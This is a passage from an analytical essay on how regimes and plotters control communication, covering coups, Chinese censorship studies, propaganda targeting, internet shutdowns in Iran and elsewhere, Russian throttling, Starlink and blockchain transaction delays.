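Soldiers face a similar problem during a coup. In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh treats a coup as a coordination game within the armed forces. Most officers want to avoid fighting their colleagues and to end up on the winning side, so they support whichever side they expect the others to support. Plotters win by making their success appear inevitable, which Singh calls "making a fact". His evidence includes a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about 300 hours of interviews with participants, and a detailed study of Ghana's coups.

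A small force may go to a radio station before an arsenal because a broadcast reaches officers in every barracks at once, and each knows the others are hearing it. If nobody contradicts the claim that the army has taken control, officers may accept it and so make it true. Singh finds that coup attempts by generals succeed more often than those by middle-ranking officers, and that attempts by the lowest ranks succeed least often. Generals can shape expectations in meetings and through the chain of command, whereas lower ranks have to seize a public channel. Generals also command more troops, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of communication. The finding concerns coups that need many people's cooperation, which an AI-enabled coup might not need.

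The 2016 coup attempt in Turkey shows what can happen when plotters seize one communication channel and leave others working. On the evening of 15 July, soldiers blocked bridges over the Bosphorus in Istanbul. The prime minister, Binali Yıldırım, phoned a private television station and said that a group within the military was acting illegally. Soldiers also entered the state broadcaster, TRT, and shortly after midnight forced a presenter to read a statement declaring that the armed forces had taken over and imposing a curfew.

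Within about half an hour, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appeared on the private channel CNN Türk by video call. The presenter held her phone up to the studio camera while he urged people to go to public squares and airports. Mosques repeated the call over their loudspeakers. The commander of the Istanbul-based First Army also publicly rejected the coup. Large crowds confronted the soldiers. Soldiers later entered CNN Türk's building as well, but the attempt had largely collapsed by morning. About 250 people died, not counting the plotters.

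Seizing TRT would have been far more useful to the plotters if it had been the only way to reach a national audience, but by 2016 the president could also reach one with a phone and a private studio. The broadcast video call did more than many private calls could have done, because viewers, including officers who had not chosen a side, could see that he was free and knew that others could see it too. The plotters had a reason to leave the mobile network running, since they were using a WhatsApp group to coordinate their own units.

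The broadcast was probably not the only reason the coup failed. The plotters started hours earlier than planned because they feared discovery, they failed to capture Erdoğan, and most senior commanders did not join them. Nobody can know what the undecided officers would have done if his call had not been broadcast. The events fit Singh's account well, but they also fit the simpler explanation that the plotters had too few troops.

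### Which posts Chinese censors removed

If rulers mainly fear coordination, censors should worry more about messages that bring people together than about complaints. King, Pan and Roberts tested this in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013). They downloaded posts on 85 topic areas from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services in the first half of 2011, before censors could reach them, and later checked which had disappeared. Censors had removed about 13 per cent of the posts.

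The researchers then sorted 87 bursts of discussion by the event behind each one. Some events had collective-action potential, meaning that discussion of them could help people organise, while others concerned government policy or ordinary news. The removal rate rose by an average of 27 percentage points during bursts about events with collective-action potential, compared with other times, but did not rise during bursts about policy or other news. Censors removed posts about events with collective-action potential whether the writers supported or attacked the government. They also heavily targeted pornography and criticism of the censors.

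One of these events had little to do with politics. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, a rumour spread in Zhejiang province that the iodine in table salt protected people from radiation. Residents rushed to buy salt, and censors removed posts about it. The researchers think the censors cared that people were moving in large numbers, whatever their reason.

That study only recorded which posts disappeared, and posts about protests may have differed from the rest in other ways. For *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China* (2014), the same researchers ran an experiment in which they submitted 1,200 posts of their own to 100 Chinese social media sites, randomly varying the subject and whether each post supported or criticised the government. Posts about events with collective-action potential were roughly 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to be missing than posts about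 other events, while criticism made no clear difference. The researchers also set up their own social media site and obtained censorship software from a Chinese company, whose support staff explained how to use it. Many sites held posts for review before anyone could read them, so some calls to act never appeared at all. An AI model that refused to help write such a call would interfere even earlier, while it was being drafted.

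A government has reason to leave some criticism online. In the research review *Information Control in Autocracies*, Talgatova (2026) points out that autocrats need to know about public grievances to manage threats from below. Complaints about a corrupt local official can be useful to the leaders in Beijing, at least as long as the people complaining don't gather to protest.

Later researchers have challenged the idea that criticism is safe from censorship. Several studies reviewed by Talgatova found that censors in China and elsewhere also suppress criticism that contains no call to organise. One found that Chinese censors tolerated complaints about the government's performance more readily than challenges to the Communist Party's right to rule. Gueorguiev and Malesky, in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* (2019), argued that the uncensored criticism in the earlier data included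 comments on policies on which the government had asked for public comment. In Russia, private companies disproportionately removed advertisements containing anti-regime messages or calls to mobilise, even without explicit orders from the state.

These findings weaken the claim that Chinese censors allow criticism in general, but they do less to weaken the view that censors fear coordination. A post denying the Party's right to rule does not give a time or place for a protest, but readers learn from it that someone is willing to deny that right publicly, and they learn from the replies who agrees. By Chwe's reasoning, that can prepare people to act together later. On this broad reading, however, almost any popular criticism has collective-action potential, and the theory becomes difficult to refute. The original posts also date from 2011 and 2013, so they cannot establish what Chinese censors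 remove now.

### Who should receive the propaganda

Rulers send messages as well as suppressing them, and they have to decide whom to reach. *Authoritarian Propaganda and Social Networks* (Sonin, 2025) gives a mathematical argument that targeting the best-connected person can be a mistake, even though that person seems the obvious choice for spreading the message to everyone else.

In his model, citizens want to support a competent leader and oppose an incompetent one, but cannot tell which they have. The prior probability *q* that the leader is competent is below one half, so without news they oppose the leader. The regime runs the only news source. It always reports a competent leader as competent, and reports an incompetent one as competent with probability *s*, the "slant". A citizen spends *c* in money or effort to follow the news, but may instead get it from a friend without spending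 anything. Each link between friends passes on the news with probability *p*.

The news is worth *V* = *q* − (1 − *q*)*s* to a citizen, so more slant makes it less valuable. Someone with no informed friends follows it if *V* is at least *c*. Someone who could get it from one informed friend follows it only if *V* is at least *c*/(1 − *p*). Suppose *q* is 0.4 and *c* is 0.1. A citizen with no informed friends accepts a slant of up to 0.5. If an informed friend would pass on the news half the time, the limit falls to about 0.33. The regime has to slant its news less because people can get it second-hand, even though their friends add no opposing information.

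In a group of three people, one in the centre is connected to two at the edge, and links again work half the time. The options compare as follows.

| Who follows the news directly | Greatest slant they accept | Expected supporters out of three |
|---|---|---|
| The person in the centre | 0.50 | 1.40 |
| The two people at the edge | 0.44 | 1.83 |
| All three | 0 | 1.20 |

The regime does best by reaching the two people at the edge and letting the centre hear from them. The two can hear from each other only when both links work, which happens a quarter of the time, so each still has good reason to follow the news directly. The person in the centre has two chances of hearing it from someone else, and so has the least reason to follow it directly. The regime should reach the centre, as is usually advised, if links almost always work, and should reach everyone directly if they hardly ever do.

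Sonin finds that propaganda has its greatest effect when citizens almost never or almost always pass information to each other. He connects the first case with Hannah Arendt's claim that totalitarian leaders can expect complete loyalty only from isolated people. On this account, a regime may gain from cutting the links between citizens even if those citizens were only repeating the official news.

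Sonin does not test the model on data from any country, and it leaves out the coordination problem, since each citizen's reward depends on whether the leader is competent and never on how many others support or oppose him. The model also covers who should receive propaganda, but not whose messages a censor should block. In Granovetter's crowd, a censor would have to cut off the people about to join next, wherever they are in the network. The regime would have to find out who they are, and people who might join a revolt have good reason to hide it.

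## Blocking messages: shutdowns, filters and lists of permitted sites

A censor who cannot tell which people are about to join a revolt can still disconnect everyone, though this also cuts off shops, hospitals and the government's own supporters. Narrower blocks do less damage but require more information, better equipment or the help of a private company.

### How each kind of block works

Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce which addresses they can reach. If a country's networks withdraw these announcements, replies from abroad have no route back. Egypt did this in January 2011. An operator can get almost the same result by leaving the announcements in place and discarding the traffic at the border. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that Iran had moved from withdrawing routes to discarding traffic. In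 November 2019, the share of Iran's address blocks with a public route fell from 85.1 to 54.7 per cent. In both shutdowns of 2026, it stayed above 80 per cent, although almost no traffic got through.

Censors can block individual sites by giving false answers to name lookups. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) describes how Iran's filters intercept a request for a banned name and return an address inside the country that leads to a block page. Switching to a foreign resolver does not help unless the user also encrypts the request, because the filters sit on the path between the user and the resolver.

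A filter can also drop everything sent to a listed numerical address, but many unrelated services may share that address. In April 2018, Russia's regulator blocked millions of addresses belonging to Amazon and Google because the messaging service Telegram was using their servers. Other businesses lost service, Telegram kept working, and Russia lifted the ban in 2020. More expensive equipment reads the start of each connection. Iran's equipment looks for the site's name in the first packet of data and, if the name is banned, sends a forged signal that ends the connection. It also filters a type of traffic that many virtual private networks (VPNs) use. A VPN hides the user's real destination from the access provider by sending traffic through an encrypted tunnel to a server elsewhere.

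Other blocks act on the user's equipment or subscription. In October 2019, Apple withdrew HKmap.live, an app that showed the positions of police and protesters in Hong Kong. Removing an app from the store stops new downloads, but people who already have it can usually keep using it until it needs an update. A mobile operator can also disconnect a single SIM card, the chip that identifies a subscriber. The New York Times reported in November 2015 that residents of Xinjiang, in western China, had lost their mobile service after using tools to get around the filters, and had to visit the police to ask for it back.

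Satellite internet bypasses domestic network operators, so a government may try to jam it by transmitting radio noise on the frequencies terminals use. It can also jam the GPS signals terminals use to work out their position. Both kinds of jamming need transmitters near the users, and GPS jamming disrupts navigation for everyone else in the area.

An allow-list blocks everything the censor has not approved, including things a list of banned sites would miss, such as a new VPN server or an organiser's new website. The list can name sites, users or types of traffic. *Iran's Stealth Internet Blackout* (2025) reports that Iran permitted only certain protocols during its shutdown of June 2025, and traces the filtering to one border gateway.

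| Technique | Precision | Cost to the blocker | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing routes | A network or a country | Simple to do, but halts trade and official business | Plain to users and to outside monitors |
| Discarding traffic at the border | A country, with exceptions if wanted | The same losses, and needs control of the gateway | Plain to users, absent from routing data |
| False name lookups | One site name | Very low | Often a block page |
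| Filtering by address | One server and whatever shares it | Low, apart from damage to other services | An error that outsiders can test for |
| Inspecting connections | One site or protocol | Costly equipment and constant updating | Easy to mistake for a fault |
| Removing an app | One app in one country | Low if the store's owner complies | The app is missing from the store |
| Disconnecting a SIM card | One subscriber | Low where buyers must register their names | Hardly anyone but the subscriber notices |
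| Jamming satellites | Roughly a district | Many transmitters, and disruption to navigation | Users notice, and radio equipment can detect it |
| Allow-list | Everything except the permitted sites or users | Upkeep, and the loss of whatever is left off | Plain to users, but outsiders may mistake it for recovery |

### What the annual count includes

The digital rights organisation Access Now and its partners documented at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, compared with 304 in 2024 (*Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, 2026). Access Now defines a shutdown as an intentional disruption that makes the internet or electronic communications inaccessible or effectively unusable for a particular population or place. This includes blocks on single platforms and throttling severe enough to make a service useless.

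The total is a poor measure of how many people lost access, or for how long. A 90-minute outage in one district counts as much as a month without internet across a whole country. Myanmar, with 95 shutdowns, and India, with 65, account for just over half of the total, while Iran had 11. Access Now's *When repression meets resistance* (2026) lists only 20 shutdowns by Russia, but the organization is still trying to verify indications of hundreds or even thousands of disruptions there. Including them could multiply the world total.

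The rise from 304 shutdowns in 2024 to 313 in 2025 also shows little by itself. Schneier on Security's *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns* (2025) reported an earlier count of 296 for 2024. The later revision added eight shutdowns, almost as many as the apparent increase the next year. Definitions affect the count even more. Surfshark, a company that sells VPNs, counted only 81 new restrictions in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Internet censorship hit 'half the world's population' in 2025, Surfshark warns* (2026).

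The change in how long shutdowns last is clearer. Access Now found 75 shutdowns in 33 countries still in force at the start of 2026, up from 54 in 26 countries a year earlier. Short shutdowns also continue. Ohlsen (2026) reports in *Natural disasters and government interference* that Sudan and Iraq cut access from April to June 2026 to stop cheating in national exams. Sudan did so ten times, for about three and a half hours each, and Iraq three times, for about 90 minutes each.

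### Iran's two shutdowns in 2026

ACLED's *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026) points out that Iran began restricting access in response to protests, before the war started in February, although many people attribute the blackout to the war. Measurements show two separate national shutdowns with a month of restricted access between them.

The first restrictions were local. From 29 December 2025, people in Tehran and several provincial cities reported outages and slow connections, mostly in commercial districts and places where protests were likely. Such cuts, made at individual cell towers or exchanges, hardly appear in national traffic figures, but Aceto and colleagues found an indirect sign of them in data from Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of the world's web traffic. The traffic that Cloudflare judged to come from humans in Iran fell to about 35 per cent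 of its reference level on 4 January, while the share from automated programs rose, because people give up on a bad connection sooner than software does.

Iran's national shutdown began on 8 January. Traffic started to collapse at about 20:00 Tehran time and had almost stopped a little over two hours later. At first the government also cut its own domestic network, landlines and the SIM cards of privileged users. *Inside Iran's Internet Blackout* (2026), a podcast from the network analysis company Kentik, reports that the disruption also affected phone calls, text messages and the satellite service Starlink.

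The end date of this shutdown depends on the measure used. Aceto and colleagues count about ten days, up to the first signs of recovery on 18 January. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka count to 25 January, when many more Iranian machines began responding to scans. Cloudflare (2026) recorded a small return of traffic on 21 January that lasted about a day, another brief return on 25 January, and a fuller recovery only from 27 January.

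That recovery was limited to a list of permitted sites. Google, Gmail, Apple's and Google's app stores, GitHub and ChatGPT worked. Instagram, Telegram, YouTube and X still required a VPN, and WhatsApp, which had generally worked before January, was blocked. Traffic was at about a quarter of its earlier level.

On 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran's internet traffic fell at about 10:30 that morning to well under 1 per cent of previous levels. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka give the shutdown's length as 86 days, counting from 1 March, when their scans show the full collapse. Counting from 28 February, when traffic data show the drop, gives 87 days to 26 May, or 88 if both end dates are included. NetBlocks, a monitoring group, measured 2,093 hours, or just over 87 days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran begins lifting internet blockade after historic blackout*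 (2026).

The same article calls Iran's shutdown the longest internet shutdown in history, but Madory's *Iran's Internet Blackout* points out that Libya's national shutdown in 2011 lasted longer, at nearly six months. Madory considers Iran's arguably the largest, because Iran has about 15 times as many people as Libya had then.

Iran justified its restrictions as a defence against cyberattacks. In May, the communications minister said that about 500 communications sites had come under attack during the war. *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026), by Filterwatch, a group that monitors internet policy in Iran, cites this figure as a reason to doubt the justification. The figure is weak evidence either way, since nobody knows how many attacks would have succeeded without the restrictions.

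Access began to return on 26 May. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka had been testing one address in each block of Iranian internet addresses from five cities around the world. The routing announcements barely changed, but within one period of about 18 hours, roughly the same 430 blocks changed state as seen from all five cities, which suggests one central decision.

How far access recovered also depends on the measure. OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) reports that NetBlocks put the ability of devices to connect at 86 per cent, while Kentik put the amount of data they transferred at about 40 per cent. Kentik's figure better reflects what people could do online. Traffic measured by Cloudflare later peaked at 90 per cent of its pre-shutdown level, then settled at about 59 per cent, close to the restricted level of February.

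Counting machines is even more misleading, because it suggests that the shutdowns greatly improved Iran's connections. After both shutdowns, internet scans found about 3.6 times as many Iranian machines as before January, but Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka showed that most of them did not exist. Equipment at the border was sending identical answers to one kind of query on behalf of whole blocks of addresses, including addresses that no device can have.

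The decision to restore internet access also exposed a dispute within the state. President Masoud Pezeshkian set up a special committee on 12 May, which voted nine to two on 25 May to restore access. The next day, an administrative court ordered the committee to suspend its work, but the restoration went ahead. One of the president's deputies then published a survey in which only 8.2 per cent of respondents wanted to keep the existing restrictions and 78 per cent described internet access as unfair. These figures deserve some caution because the government was using the survey to defend its decision.

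### Permitted people and permitted sites

That complaint probably arose partly because some people had kept their access. Filterwatch's *Wartime Digital Isolation* (2026) reports that individuals with "white SIM cards" could use the global internet through their mobile operators, while larger institutions had access at particular locations. It cites research by the fact-checking group Factnameh, which found that in both shutdowns independent and reformist outlets stopped publishing while selected channels linked to the state and the Revolutionary Guards continued. As in Hardin's account of the state, officials and supporters could still coordinate, while potential opponents largely could not.

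On 14 April, the government formally introduced a paid version called "Internet Pro" for approved users such as companies and researchers. Filterwatch describes access to foreign sites with little or no disruption, whereas *The price of access* describes a narrow set of services on restricted SIM cards. In both accounts, users had to qualify. In an earlier trial at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce, applicants had to prove their identity in person, register a fixed address for their connection and sign a pledge not to misuse it. Such a scheme also makes users easier to observe, because the state knows in advance who is behind each connection.

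Madory reports in *Internet and Airstrikes* that some users shared their permitted connections with others, and that the government cracked down on the sharing. The state can also withdraw a white SIM card from a journalist or a business owner, which gives that person a reason to stay on good terms with officials.

Tiered access reduces the cost of a shutdown but does not remove it. *From War to Sovereignty* (2026), by the outage-measurement group IODA, cites Factnameh's estimate that Iran's economy lost about 40 million dollars a day. The domestic network limits some of the damage. Report's *Iran launches domestic satellite internet project to counter Starlink* (2026) quotes Iran's top internet official as saying in November 2026 that local banking, ride-hailing and messaging worked even without a foreign connection, although the network had not reached its targets.

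Unlike white SIM cards and Internet Pro, which give selected people access, Russia's allow-list mainly selects which services stay available. During 2025, Russian authorities repeatedly cut mobile internet across nearly every region, usually giving drone attacks as the reason. Access Now disputes this, because drones do not strictly need mobile internet and many of the cuts came in places without attacks. In September 2025, Russia's digital ministry published a list of services that would keep working during such cuts. It included government sites, the social network VK, the search company Yandex, large online shops and Max, a state-backed messaging app. Freedom House's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026) reports that President Vladimir Putin also tightened control over internet providers to keep approved sites available during shutdowns.

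During a mobile cut in Russia, a shopkeeper and a minister in the same town can open the same list of permitted sites, though both may have unrestricted access at home if their fixed line still works. In Iran, the minister may have the whole internet while the shopkeeper has only the domestic network. Nobody has to vet millions of people under Russia's approach, and it keeps payments and taxis running, so a cut meets less resistance. But it gives loyal people no more access than anyone else. Iran used both kinds of list in 2026, a list of permitted services in February and a list of privileged users for most of the year.

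### Starlink and the decisions of a private owner

Elon Musk's company SpaceX owns Starlink and can switch its service on or off by area. Ukraine's armed forces relied heavily on Starlink after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and two of Musk's decisions that year remain disputed.

Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) originally said that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off Starlink coverage near Crimea, and that Ukrainian naval drones on their way to attack the Russian fleet had lost their connection. Musk replied that Starlink had never been active there and that he had refused an urgent request to activate it, and Isaacson accepted the correction. In July 2025, Reuters reported another incident, citing three people familiar with the matter, in which Musk ordered coverage cut in parts of Ukraine, including the Kherson region, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in late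 September 2022. At least a hundred terminals reportedly lost service. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

Whether Musk switched off a working service in Crimea or declined to extend one there matters for judging him, because switching it off would be the more aggressive act. In either case, the owner of a company decided whether an army could communicate during an attack, and Ukraine had no equivalent service to turn to.

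In Iran, people used smuggled Starlink terminals to get around the shutdowns, and the authorities responded with jamming and arrests. Iran's armed forces may have used the network as well. According to a Washington Post report relayed by the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, two unnamed people said SpaceX had concluded in March 2026 that Iran was exploiting Starlink in attacks on American forces. Less than two months earlier, Musk had taken steps to stop Russia from using it in the war in Ukraine. If the report is right, SpaceX has more control over where Starlink works than over who uses it.

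Governments now interfere with satellite access more often. Access Now recorded 14 cut-offs of satellite internet in 2025, compared with four the year before. The 2025 cut-offs took place in seven countries, including Iran, Myanmar and Tanzania.

### When blocking dampens protest and when it backfires

There is good evidence that communication services help people to protest. In *Social Media and Protest Participation* (2020), Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova studied how the spread of the social network VK affected the Russian protests of 2011. Some cities took up VK early because students who came from them happened to have studied with its founder, which let the researchers separate VK's effect from other differences between cities. A 10 per cent increase in VK's reach raised the number of protesters by 19 per cent. VK appeared to increase protest by making coordination easier, since it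 did not turn people against the government.

Removing a network halfway through a protest does not necessarily have the opposite effect. *Media Disruption and Revolutionary Unrest* (Hassanpour, 2014) examines the case of Egypt, which cut the internet and mobile phones in the early hours of 28 January 2011, three days after mass protests began. That day, protests in Cairo spread from Tahrir Square to many other parts of the city, where the police found them harder to contain. Hassanpour argues that the cut alerted people who had taken no interest in politics, forced others to go out and meet face to face, and left local groups to organise themselves.

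He supports this with a version of Granovetter's threshold model in which people watch their own contacts instead of the whole crowd. Suppose a resident will join once 30 per cent of the people she is in touch with have joined. She has 20 contacts online, and three of them (15 per cent) are marching, so she stays at home. After the cut, she is in touch with only five neighbours. If two of them (40 per cent) are marching, she goes. A resident whose neighbours all stay indoors would become less likely to join. The cut makes people's decisions depend more on those nearby, and it increases protest only if enough willing people are already scattered around the city.

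The Egyptian evidence comes mainly from one day in Cairo, Friday 28 January. Organisers had already called for marches that day, when crowds would be leaving midday prayers at mosques all over the city. The protests might therefore have spread out even without the shutdown. President Hosni Mubarak resigned two weeks later, after the government had restored the internet, so his resignation doesn't show what effect the shutdown had.

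Studies of several shutdowns also find little sign that they reliably stop protests. Rydzak's *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019) used daily data from India and found that violent protest increased after shutdowns, while the effect on peaceful protest was unclear. He suggests that riots need much less coordination than peaceful marches. *Dissent Does Not Die in Darkness* (Rydzak, Karanja and Opiyo, 2020) found that protests in African countries often continued during shutdowns and sometimes escalated. However, governments tend to order shutdowns when they expect trouble, so some of these protests might have grown even without a shutdown.

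A government can also benefit from a shutdown even if it does not expect the shutdown to stop protest. Gohdes found in *Pulling the Plug* (2015) that Syrian government forces killed more people during network blackouts, especially where they were fighting armed opponents. Access Now found that 70 of the shutdowns in 2025 coincided with grave human rights abuses. In Tanzania, people filmed killings during the five-day blackout around the October 2025 election, but most of the footage could not spread widely until the blackout ended. Iran's protests largely subsided in January 2026, but security forces were also killing protesters then, so the shutdown's effect is impossible to isolate.

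Blocking a single platform can prompt its users to get around other blocks too. China blocked Instagram in September 2014, during mass protests in Hong Kong. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) tracked millions of actions by Chinese social media users and found that the block led millions of people to get VPNs. Many had used Instagram for entertainment, but a VPN also gave them access to everything else that China blocked. These new VPN users joined Twitter and Facebook, read banned Wikipedia pages and followed political activists. The study measured access to information, and greater access did not produce a wave of protest in mainland China.

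A block that is easy to evade can still work if people care little about what it blocks. When Ukraine banned VK in 2017, users could legally and easily get round the ban. Golovchenko, in *Fighting Propaganda with Censorship* (2022), found that activity on VK still fell, at least as much among users with strong ties to Russia as among others. Chen and Yang, in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months. Access alone did not lead them to read politically sensitive news. When Chen and Yang temporarily encouraged students to visit foreign news sites, many kept reading them afterwards and changed their political views, so years of censorship had left them more unfamiliar with such news than opposed to it.

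These results fit together fairly well. A block is most likely to dampen dissent when it is old or gradual, when most people have acceptable substitutes, and when the protest is small enough to depend on a few organisers. It is most likely to backfire when apolitical people are already angry and it suddenly takes away something they use every day. Nepal met most of the conditions for a backlash in September 2025. The government blocked 26 social media platforms on 4 September, amid widespread anger about corruption. Large protests followed on 8 September, police killed 19 people, and the prime minister resigned the next day. The ban had helped to draw the crowds, though the killings probably did more to force his resignation.

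Allow-lists may avoid some of this backlash. A Russian who can still pay for groceries and message relatives during a shutdown has less reason to look for a VPN or go outside to find out what is happening. Iran's experience is less encouraging for a government. In May, 47.5 per cent of those surveyed said the restrictions had harmed their business or income, and they could compare themselves with privileged users.

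## Delaying messages: slowed connections and control over order

A government that fears the backlash from a sudden ban can slow a service instead of blocking it. The service's users lose less at once and cannot be sure that anyone is interfering, but many of their messages still arrive too late to be useful.

How long the delay has to be depends on how soon the recipient must act. If the organiser sends the call to Saturday's demonstration on Thursday evening, a six-hour delay makes almost no difference. But if the organiser finds at 11:45 on Saturday that police have closed the square, and sends out a new meeting place, a 20-minute delay works as well as blocking the message.

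Delay can do harm even when everyone gets the message in time. If some people read about the new meeting place at 11:46 and others at 11:58, the early readers cannot tell how many others know. The news does not become common knowledge, so some of the early readers may go home.

A slow service also looks like a faulty one, which makes interference easier to deny. Government websites went down when Russia began slowing Twitter in March 2021, and the telecommunications company Rostelecom blamed a failure in one of its data centres. According to Access Now's *Russia throttled Twitter*, technology companies and Russian civil society doubted such explanations but needed technical evidence to refute them.

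### How Russia slowed Twitter in 2021

Throttling means deliberately slowing a connection or service without cutting it off. Russia's internet regulator, Roskomnadzor, announced on 10 March 2021 that it would do this to Twitter on all mobile devices and half of desktop devices. It complained that about 3,168 tweets with illegal content were still online, as Global Voices' *Russian internet regulator Roskomnadzor throttles Twitter loading speeds* (2021) reported. Xue, Ramesh and colleagues (2021), in *Throttling Twitter*, worked out what happened to a connection:

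1. The user's device opened an encrypted connection and, as usual, sent the site's name unencrypted at the start.
2. A filtering device close to the user, within the first five machines on the route, read the name.
3. If the name belonged to Twitter, the filter discarded any data above a limit of 130 to 150 kilobits per second, in both directions.
4. The sending computer noticed that packets had gone missing, sent them again and slowed down, as it would on a congested line.

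At that speed, the 383-kilobyte picture the researchers used in their tests takes 20 to 24 seconds to load. On an ordinary connection of 10 megabits per second, it loads in about a third of a second.

To show that this was not congestion, the researchers recorded a download of the picture over a Russian connection that nobody was slowing. They then replayed the recording between other Russian connections and a server at their university, without contacting Twitter. The replay was slow, but it ran at full speed when they flipped every bit, which removed Twitter's name and kept the traffic's size and timing the same. Seven of their eight Russian connections showed the slowdown. A public website that let people compare Twitter's speed with another site's also recorded large slowdowns on 401 Russian networks.

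The same test was inconclusive on one mobile network, which was already slowing all uploads to about 130 kilobits per second, perhaps because of the customer's price plan. The researchers could not tell whether the network also had a separate limit for Twitter. They also could not study the throttling from abroad, because only connections opened inside Russia triggered it. They sent test traffic to 1,297 servers in the country and found no throttling.

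The results were nearly identical across providers, which suggested central control. Russian providers had previously run their own filters, using a list from the regulator, Roskomnadzor. The regulator controlled the new equipment directly, so it no longer had to rely on hundreds of companies to carry out its orders.

For the first day, Roskomnadzor's filter mistakenly slowed microsoft.com and reddit.com because it matched any site name containing "t.co", Twitter's address for shortened links. The regulator said that it was slowing only pictures, audio and video, but Xue and colleagues found that it also slowed a server holding code that Twitter needed to work.

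In April, Roskomnadzor threatened to block Twitter completely unless it complied by 15 May. Twitter removed 91 per cent of the content in question, and on 17 May the regulator lifted the throttling on fixed lines but kept it on mobile networks. Twitter also faced fines, and these, the throttling or the threat of a full block could have persuaded it. The episode therefore doesn't prove that throttling succeeds, though Xue and colleagues take it as proof.

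They also describe the episode as the first large-scale use of targeted throttling for censorship. Matthew Finkel of the Tor Project disputed similar claims in the press, pointing out in *Throttling* (2021) that Iran had used a very similar technique almost a decade earlier.

### From Twitter to YouTube and Telegram

Russia has often throttled services as a step towards blocking them. After the invasion of Ukraine, its internet providers began slowing Twitter on 26 February 2022 and had switched to blocking it by 4 March, according to OONI's *New blocks emerge in Russia amid war in Ukraine* (2022).

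YouTube took longer, probably because far more Russians used it. In July 2024, Rostelecom warned that YouTube might load slowly and blamed Google's ageing equipment in Russia. On 25 July, Alexander Khinshtein, who chaired the parliamentary committee on information policy, said that YouTube's speed on computers would fall by 40 per cent that week and by up to 70 per cent the next. He described this as a deliberate measure against a company that ignored Russian law. Google denied that its equipment was at fault, but other officials continued to blame the company. Many viewers turned to VPNs, and others moved to Russian services such as VK Video.

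In August 2025, Roskomnadzor restricted voice calls on WhatsApp and Telegram, saying that fraudsters used them. Calls are easy to disrupt because speech has to arrive almost immediately. The ITU advises keeping one-way delay on telephone networks below 400 milliseconds, whereas a text message can arrive several seconds late without causing problems. In February 2026, Russia blocked WhatsApp and began slowing Telegram more generally. Russian military bloggers objected because soldiers relied on Telegram too.

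By then, the government was promoting Max, the state-backed app on its allow-list. A period of poor service gives people time to switch before a ban, which may soften the backlash. This is a plausible reading of events, but nobody can know whether the reaction would have been worse without the slow period.

### Why a small cost deters most people

The political scientist Margaret Roberts, a co-author of the studies of Chinese censors and the Instagram block, explains in *Censored* (2018) why imperfect censorship can work. She distinguishes three methods. Fear deters people with the threat of punishment, flooding buries a message under others, and friction makes information take more time, money or effort to get. A determined reader will find a VPN to read a banned article, but someone who is only mildly curious will read something else.

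Her survey of Chinese city dwellers in 2015 found that only about 5 per cent had used a VPN to get past the national filters, although VPNs were available. Those who had were younger and better educated than most. Some respondents may have hidden their use, but a great many would have had to do so for the true figure to be a majority.

Roberts also tested whether fear could explain such results. She compared pairs of social media users who had written almost identical posts, one of which censors had removed. The users whose posts were removed were more likely than the others to keep writing about the subject.

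Censors worked more slowly at weekends, and Roberts found that self-immolation protests by Tibetans drew more discussion online when they happened at a weekend. Censors could limit discussion without removing every post, but only if they acted quickly.

*Video Stream Quality Impacts Viewer Behavior* (Krishnan and Sitaraman, 2012) studied 23 million video views and found that people began to give up once a video took more than two seconds to start. Each further second drove away about another 5.8 per cent. These viewers had plenty of other videos to watch, so the figures probably overstate how quickly people would abandon news they could get nowhere else.

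Friction is least effective in a crisis, when people want information badly enough to put up with the extra trouble of getting it. *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) found that after the lockdowns of January 2020, Twitter gained users in China and people read more Wikipedia pages on sensitive political subjects unrelated to the virus. A government that relies on friction therefore keeps most people uninformed in quiet times, but can lose control over what they know during a crisis, when it most needs that control.

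### Delays on a public blockchain

Outsiders can rarely measure how long a relay holds a message back, because they do not know when the relay received the message or how it would otherwise have handled it. Public blockchains are an exception. These are transaction records that many computers keep jointly and extend in batches called blocks. Anyone can note when a transaction first appears on the network and when it enters a block. Users sign their transactions, so relays can delay or omit them but cannot edit them undetected.

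Every 12 seconds, a randomly chosen validator gets a turn to add a block to Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains. Validators are participants who have put down a deposit. The chosen validator decides which waiting transactions go into the block and in what order. Most validators hand this choice to specialist companies called builders, and relay services pass the finished blocks between builders and validators. *Why Ethereum Needs Fairness Mechanisms that Do Not Depend on Participants' Altruism* (Spiesberger, Beyer and Hartenstein, 2026) found that 91.3 per cent of blocks in 2025 came through such services. Validators sign these blocks without seeing their contents.

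On 8 August 2022, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a program on Ethereum that mixes users' money so that outsiders cannot trace payments. Nobody could delete the program, but many block builders and relay services stopped handling its transactions. In *Blockchain Censorship* (2023), Wahrstätter, Ernstberger and colleagues recorded 316.5 million transactions between April and November 2022 and measured how long each waited to enter a block. Tornado Cash transactions waited an average of 15.8 seconds in August and 29.3 seconds in November. Comparable transactions, which offered similar fees and entered the same blocks, waited 8.7 seconds in November.

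The November comparison is better evidence of the sanctions' effect than the rise from August to November. Ethereum changed how it selects validators in September, and builders took on their present role at about the same time. These changes could have contributed to the rise, but they affected both groups of transactions in the November comparison.

### How long a message waits

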